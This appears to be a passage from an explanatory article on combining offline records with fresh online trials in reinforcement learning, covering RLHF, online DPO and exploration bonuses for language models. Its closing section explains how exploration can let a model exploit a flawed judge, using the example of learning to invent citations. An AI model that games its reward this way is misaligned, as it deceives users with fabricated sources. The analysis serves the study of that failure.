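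Suppose the goal is a policy within 0.01 of the best. Leaving out constant factors, a policy learned from the record alone can have a loss of about 0.1. Learning from new trials alone would take about 10,000 attempts, mostly to compare the actions in the first state. Using both the record and new trials, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm needs about 1,600 attempts.

New data can also confirm that a policy is good. In the example with options A, B and E, a pessimistic learner would choose A, but even if A were the best option, the learner couldn't confirm this from the record. To confirm that A is within 2 percentage points of the best, it would have to establish that the other options succeed at most 22 percent of the time, and eight tries of B are too few to show that. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that verifying a policy in this way requires data on the alternatives as well as on the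 policy itself, so a record that is good enough to find the best policy may be too narrow to prove that it is the best.

### When old data mislead

When the record has poor coverage, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm does almost no worse than starting from scratch. They point out that Hy-Q's guarantee, by contrast, gets worse as coverage falls and can become weaker than that of a purely online method. Their own results count only the new data the learner collects, not the old data. They cite an earlier proof that if the learner has to collect the "old" data itself by following an existing policy, combining the two kinds of data has no advantage in the worst case.

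Both methods also assume that the old and new data follow the same rules. Two papers from 2026, *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* and *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, drop that assumption. The value of the record then depends on both what it covers and how much conditions have changed.

Suppose an action led to recovery in 52 percent of 10,000 recorded cases, but the rate has since fallen to 50 percent. The record is now off by about 2 percentage points, while an estimate from 100 new cases has a standard error of 5 points, so the record is still more accurate. After about 600 new cases, the new data alone are more accurate. If the rate had instead fallen from 90 to 50 percent, the new data alone would be more accurate almost from the start, and pooling the record with 1,000 new cases would give an estimate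 of 86 percent.

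## Training language models on fixed or freshly collected responses

Developers of language models also choose between a fixed record and new trials, but trials are much less risky for them than for a bank or a hospital. The model writes two responses and a judge picks the better one. No user sees the bad responses, so they harm nobody, and the main cost is the judging. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed set of responses wastes expensive human feedback, because the learner can't adapt what it tries. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, fresh responses worked better than fixed ones. The evidence for deliberately seeking out unfamiliar responses is more mixed.

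### Learning from comparisons

This is a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the case and every possible response is an option. Judges usually find it easier to compare two responses than to score one, so the recorded outcome is a choice. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

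$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If the rewards differ by 1, the better response wins 73 percent of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then adjust the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats

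$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

as the reward, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting version and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training on a comparison makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the starting version, and the rejected one less likely.

Either method can work offline, using only comparisons collected before training. In the online version, the current model writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the developers update the model and repeat. The judge may be a person, but in most experiments it is another model.

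### Responses nobody judged

Suppose every summary in a fixed set has between 20 and 60 words, and judges usually preferred the longer of two. A reward model trained on these judgments may give 300-word summaries even higher scores. The language model then learns to write 300-word summaries, which no judge has seen. With online training, the language model would produce some summaries of 80 words first, and judges could reject them.

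Coverage here means how well the judged responses represent those that a better model would write. Suppose the best kind of response makes up 1 percent of what the starting model writes. A comparison shows whether that kind is better only if exactly one of the two responses is of that kind, which is true of about 200 pairs in 10,000. If a first round of training raises the share to 20 percent, it is true of about 3,200 of the next 10,000 pairs.

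Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this improvement needs no exploration bonus. They measure coverage by a number $C$, similar to the coverage coefficient for sequences of decisions but based on features of the responses. It is large if the responses that the target model would write vary in ways that those of the starting model seldom do. To get within an error of $\varepsilon$ of the target, offline training can need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Online DPO needs about

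$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting model. With $C$ at 10,000, $R$ at 10 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, that is a million comparisons offline and about 46,000 online, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

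Online DPO explores somewhat even without a bonus, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) also proves guarantees for greedy methods, which follow their current estimates and so avoid the heavy computation that pessimism requires. But random sampling finds only the kinds of responses the model already writes occasionally. Kim and colleagues' online method still needs about $C$ comparisons in its first round. If the best kind of response appears once in a million, 10,000 pairs will almost certainly not include one.

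A fixed set of responses can have better coverage if other models or people wrote them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) compared each model's own responses to 2,000 prompts with responses from a standard dataset. The models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84 to 97 percent of comparisons, so the dataset contained many responses they would rarely have written. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of the responses from the current model and half from a distribution designed in advance to cover every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting model's coverage is. But their method must compute a separate distribution for each prompt, and they did not test it on a language model.

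### What fresh responses gained

Several 2024 comparisons favoured online over offline training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Tang and others that found a clear advantage. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three more, but argues that offline methods are still worth improving.

A later paper, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), examined how fresh the responses need to be, using tasks with and without checkable answers. Fully online DPO did much better than offline DPO. A "semi-online" version, which less often updates the model that writes the responses, did nearly as well as the fully online one.

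Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, on general chat. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The starting model won 32.0 percent of the time. Three passes over a fixed set of responses raised that to 41.3 percent. Training on fresh responses raised it to 39.8 percent after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three. Both methods gave nearly the same results on general knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the fixed set did slightly better on a test of truthfulness.

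In a smaller experiment on summarising, the fixed set consisted of the responses from the first online round. Offline training stopped improving after one pass and then got worse, while online training kept its lead over five rounds. The online model received new judgements in every round, so it learned from five times as many. Some of its advantage may come from the number of judgements rather than their freshness.

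### Asking about the pairs that teach most

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, counted judgements directly and tested fresh responses with and without deliberate exploration. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Which pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random |
| Periodic | Latest model, retrained every 25,600 judgements | Random |
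| Online | Current model, updated every 64 judgements | Random, from 16 responses |
| Exploring | Current model, updated every 64 judgements | Most uncertain, from 16 responses |

The exploring method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights. For every pair of the 16 responses, each network predicts how likely the judge is to prefer one to the other. The judge then sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.

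Choosing response pairs on which the networks disagree targets reducible uncertainty. If all 100 networks predict a 50 percent chance, the two responses are probably about equally good, and the judge's choice will be random and teach little. If half the networks predict 90 percent and the other half 10, the average is also 50, but a single choice will show that many of them are wrong. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

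With fewer than 20,000 judgements, the exploring method matched offline training with 200,000. The periodic and online methods also did much better than offline training. Asghari and colleagues conclude that fresh responses and exploration each bring large gains, but the tenfold reduction in judgements comes from using both. They also project that a million judgements would match a billion offline ones. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount they tested, so it rests on a guess about the curve's shape.

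Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The usual update changes a response's probability in proportion to its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so a response with a 60 percent chance gets a signal of +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. Adding a small positive number to both signals prevented the collapse. A comparison without this fix could have made online learning look much worse than it is.

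### Bonuses that favoured familiar responses

Choosing among 16 responses doesn't help if none of them is good. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training is still limited by the responses the model produces. An exploration bonus can change that by making the model write unfamiliar responses more often.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that the theory behind several exploration bonuses was flawed. Those methods fit a reward model to the comparisons while also favouring reward models that make the best achievable score high. The score is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting language model. This looks optimistic because the comparisons contain little information about unfamiliar responses, so the reward model can rate them highly.

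With the usual penalty, known as reverse KL divergence, the bonus turns out to do nothing. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so the reward model can raise the score by adding the same amount to every reward. That changes neither its predictions nor the language model that results. In the DPO version, the bonus reduces to

$$\beta \ln \sum_y \pi(y|x),$$

which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

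With some other penalties, the bonus favours what the model already writes. A high reward for a familiar response raises the score a lot, because the model can collect it without paying much of the penalty. A high reward for a rare response raises it less. For the penalty known as forward KL divergence, the old bonus simplifies to

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

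The exploration bonus is highest when the new model behaves exactly like the starting model. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the starting model writes the familiar one 99 percent of the time. The bonus is 0 if the new model does the same, but falls to −0.64 if it writes each response half of the time.

Li and colleagues add a term to the reward inside the bonus that offsets the penalty. One version of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), for the same forward KL penalty, is

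$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \ln\left(1-\pi(y|x)\right).$$

In the example, the bonus is −4.56 if the model keeps writing the familiar response 99 percent of the time and −0.69 if it writes each response half the time, so the bonus favors exploring. In practice, the method applies the bonus only to responses that the judge rejected, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. The bonus requires no additional responses.

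The earlier methods still worked to some extent because their designers had used approximations that departed from the theory. Li and colleagues show that these practical versions are special cases of the corrected bonus. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against its starting version, with ranges covering different versions of a method. Hellinger distance is another possible penalty.

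| Bonus | Mistral, reverse KL | Mistral, Hellinger | Llama, reverse KL | Llama, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| Earlier bonus, as in the theory | 78.4 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 68.2 |
| Earlier bonuses, as used | 77.6–79.7 | – | 71.6–74.2 | – |
| GEB | 79.7–81.0 | 74.0–75.7 | 74.3–75.0 | 71.7–73.3 |

As the proof predicts, the theoretical version of the old bonus made no difference under reverse KL and made results worse under Hellinger distance. GEB gained between half a point and three points over no bonus. Li and colleagues tried several sizes of bonus and reported the best, which favours GEB slightly. On AlpacaEval, with reverse KL, the three versions of GEB scored 24.9, 26.1 and 28.3 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for no bonus.

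The gains were larger where good responses were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems, removed the 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two tries, and trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers. Given 16 attempts at each problem in three test sets, the model trained without a bonus solved 56.9 percent on average, and the versions with GEB solved 61.9 to 62.8 percent. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American competition, the share solved rose from 23 percent without the bonus to between 28 and 29 percent with GEB.

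GEB encourages exploring responses that the starting model seldom writes, but many rare responses are nonsense. It also doesn't track how much the judge's past choices have revealed about a type of response. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most exploration bonuses are uniform across tasks, and proposes one that depends on the data collected so far.

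### Rewarding answers the model has rarely reached

When a program can check answers, developers can train on correctness without a reward model. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that this narrows the range of answers the model tries. They compared all the answers a model gave during training with an equal number from its starting version. The model being trained solved more questions at first, but the starting version eventually solved more.

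As the model became more repetitive on questions it had solved, it also became more repetitive on unsolved ones, where it most needed variety. This is unexpected, because when every attempt at a question is wrong, all attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

A bonus can't count whole responses, since hardly any two are identical. Final answers are much easier to count, because the models gave fewer than 50 different ones per question on average. Song and colleagues therefore add a multiple of

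$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

to the reward, where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$. An answer earns 0.5 once the count reaches 4, and 0.1 at 100.

A model could earn this bonus just by writing its usual reasoning and putting an unusual number at the end. To prevent that, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the update, so the bonus can change only the reasoning that leads to the answer.

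With this bonus, the models solved more of the training questions but didn't consistently do better on new ones. UCB was designed for noisy outcomes, where an option may need many trials. Here the checker is always right, so one trial is enough to show that an answer is wrong, yet a wrong answer still earns a bonus of 0.2 after 25 trials. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeated visits to wrong answers hurt performance on new questions, so they tried subtracting a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer with a count of 25 gets −0.3, and only answers with a count below 4 get a positive bonus. They switch the bonus off when all answers in a group are correct, because the model would otherwise lose reward for repeating the right answer.

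Another version ignores the history and penalises repetition within each group of eight answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions the models solved at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Llama-3.1-8B trained on an easier set of questions than Qwen-2.5-7B did.

| Bonus | Llama, one attempt | Llama, 32 attempts | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
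| None | 21.5 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Simple count | 23.3 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count minus a constant | 22.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for repetition | 23.8 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

Most of these gains are only one to three points, and some are no larger than the variation between runs. Exploring more during training doesn't guarantee more varied answers afterwards. On questions it hadn't solved, Qwen averaged 4.8 different answers in eight attempts without a bonus, 4.9 with the count minus a constant and 5.4 with the penalty for repetition. When Llama trained on the harder set, subtracting a constant raised its best accuracy with one attempt from 21.8 to 24.3 percent, but lowered its best accuracy with 32 attempts from 47.4 to 44.8 percent.

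The researchers also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts. Exploration helped it solve more of them during training, but none of the methods, with or without a bonus, meaningfully improved its results on the test questions.

### Agents that expanded their abilities without a bonus

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained agents that can search a small set of documents. Some questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. The researchers gave each agent 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions and counted how many it solved at least once.

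| Training | Questions solved | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 77 | – | – |
| Copying expert solutions | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| The same reward plus a novelty bonus | 78 | 4 | 3 |

The bonus added 0.1 to the reward if no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved the same set of documents. The agent trained with it did worse, but a memory conflict on the shared computers ended that run at step 700 of 1,000. The agent without the bonus had also solved only 78 questions at step 850 and reached 81 at step 1,000, so the shorter training may explain the entire difference.

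The numbers are also small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time. On a single attempt, the plain agent solved 33.5 percent of questions, slightly fewer than the starting model's 36.3 percent.

The study suggests that a novelty bonus might be unnecessary when the starting model already tries many different solutions. Before training, the model used about 40 different sequences of searches per question in its 64 attempts. Plain reward training raised that to 45, so a bonus could hardly add much variety. Training the model to copy a fixed set of expert solutions to the same 200 training questions cut the number to 15. The agent trained on rewards solved nine questions that the copying agent couldn't, and the copying agent solved only one that the other couldn't. This difference is stronger evidence for letting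 a model try its own solutions than the study's results on the bonus.

### When the judge is wrong

A reward model can mispredict the judge's preferences, which can themselves differ from what the developers want. New judgements correct only the reward model's prediction errors. The judge's errors are a form of label bias, and exploration can make them more harmful by finding responses that exploit them.

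Suppose a judge prefers answers with invented citations to honest ones 90 percent of the time, but the starting model invents a citation in only one response in 10,000. A fixed set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such responses, too few for the reward model to learn much from them. An exploring system would be more likely to try them, because they are rare and their rewards uncertain. The reward model would soon learn that the judge likes them, and the language model would start inventing citations routinely. Exploration would therefore make the answers worse, even though the reward model would predict the judge's preferences more accurately.

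Even without a bonus, online training can magnify a judge's errors. Kim and colleagues point out that a model trained on an imperfect judge's choices will converge to that judge's preferences. They also analyse REBEL, an online method that penalises departures from the previous round's model instead of the original one. If its judge overrates a response enough to multiply the odds of choosing it by 2.7 in one round, the same error multiplies the odds by about 150 over five rounds. On AlpacaEval, REBEL peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth. A version that subtracts from the reward what the model has already learned was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1 percent.

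Experiments can easily miss this kind of failure. Asghari and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same reward model made the training judgements and graded the final models, so a response it wrongly rated highly would have counted as an improvement. Kim and colleagues' chat results are more reassuring because they trained with one judge and tested with another, though two judges can share the same weakness.

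*RewardUQ* (2026) describes two uses of uncertainty about rewards. Some methods steer the language model away from responses with uncertain rewards, so that it doesn't exploit the reward model's mistakes, while others seek out such responses to have them judged. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes a method that is pessimistic offline but seeks unfamiliar responses online, where a judge will see them.

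Asghari and colleagues' exploring method uses uncertainty to choose which pair to send to the judge, but trains the language model on the reward model's best estimate, without a bonus. A response whose reward is uncertain can therefore be judged without getting a higher reward for that uncertainty. The method does not protect against the judge preferring such a response for a bad reason.
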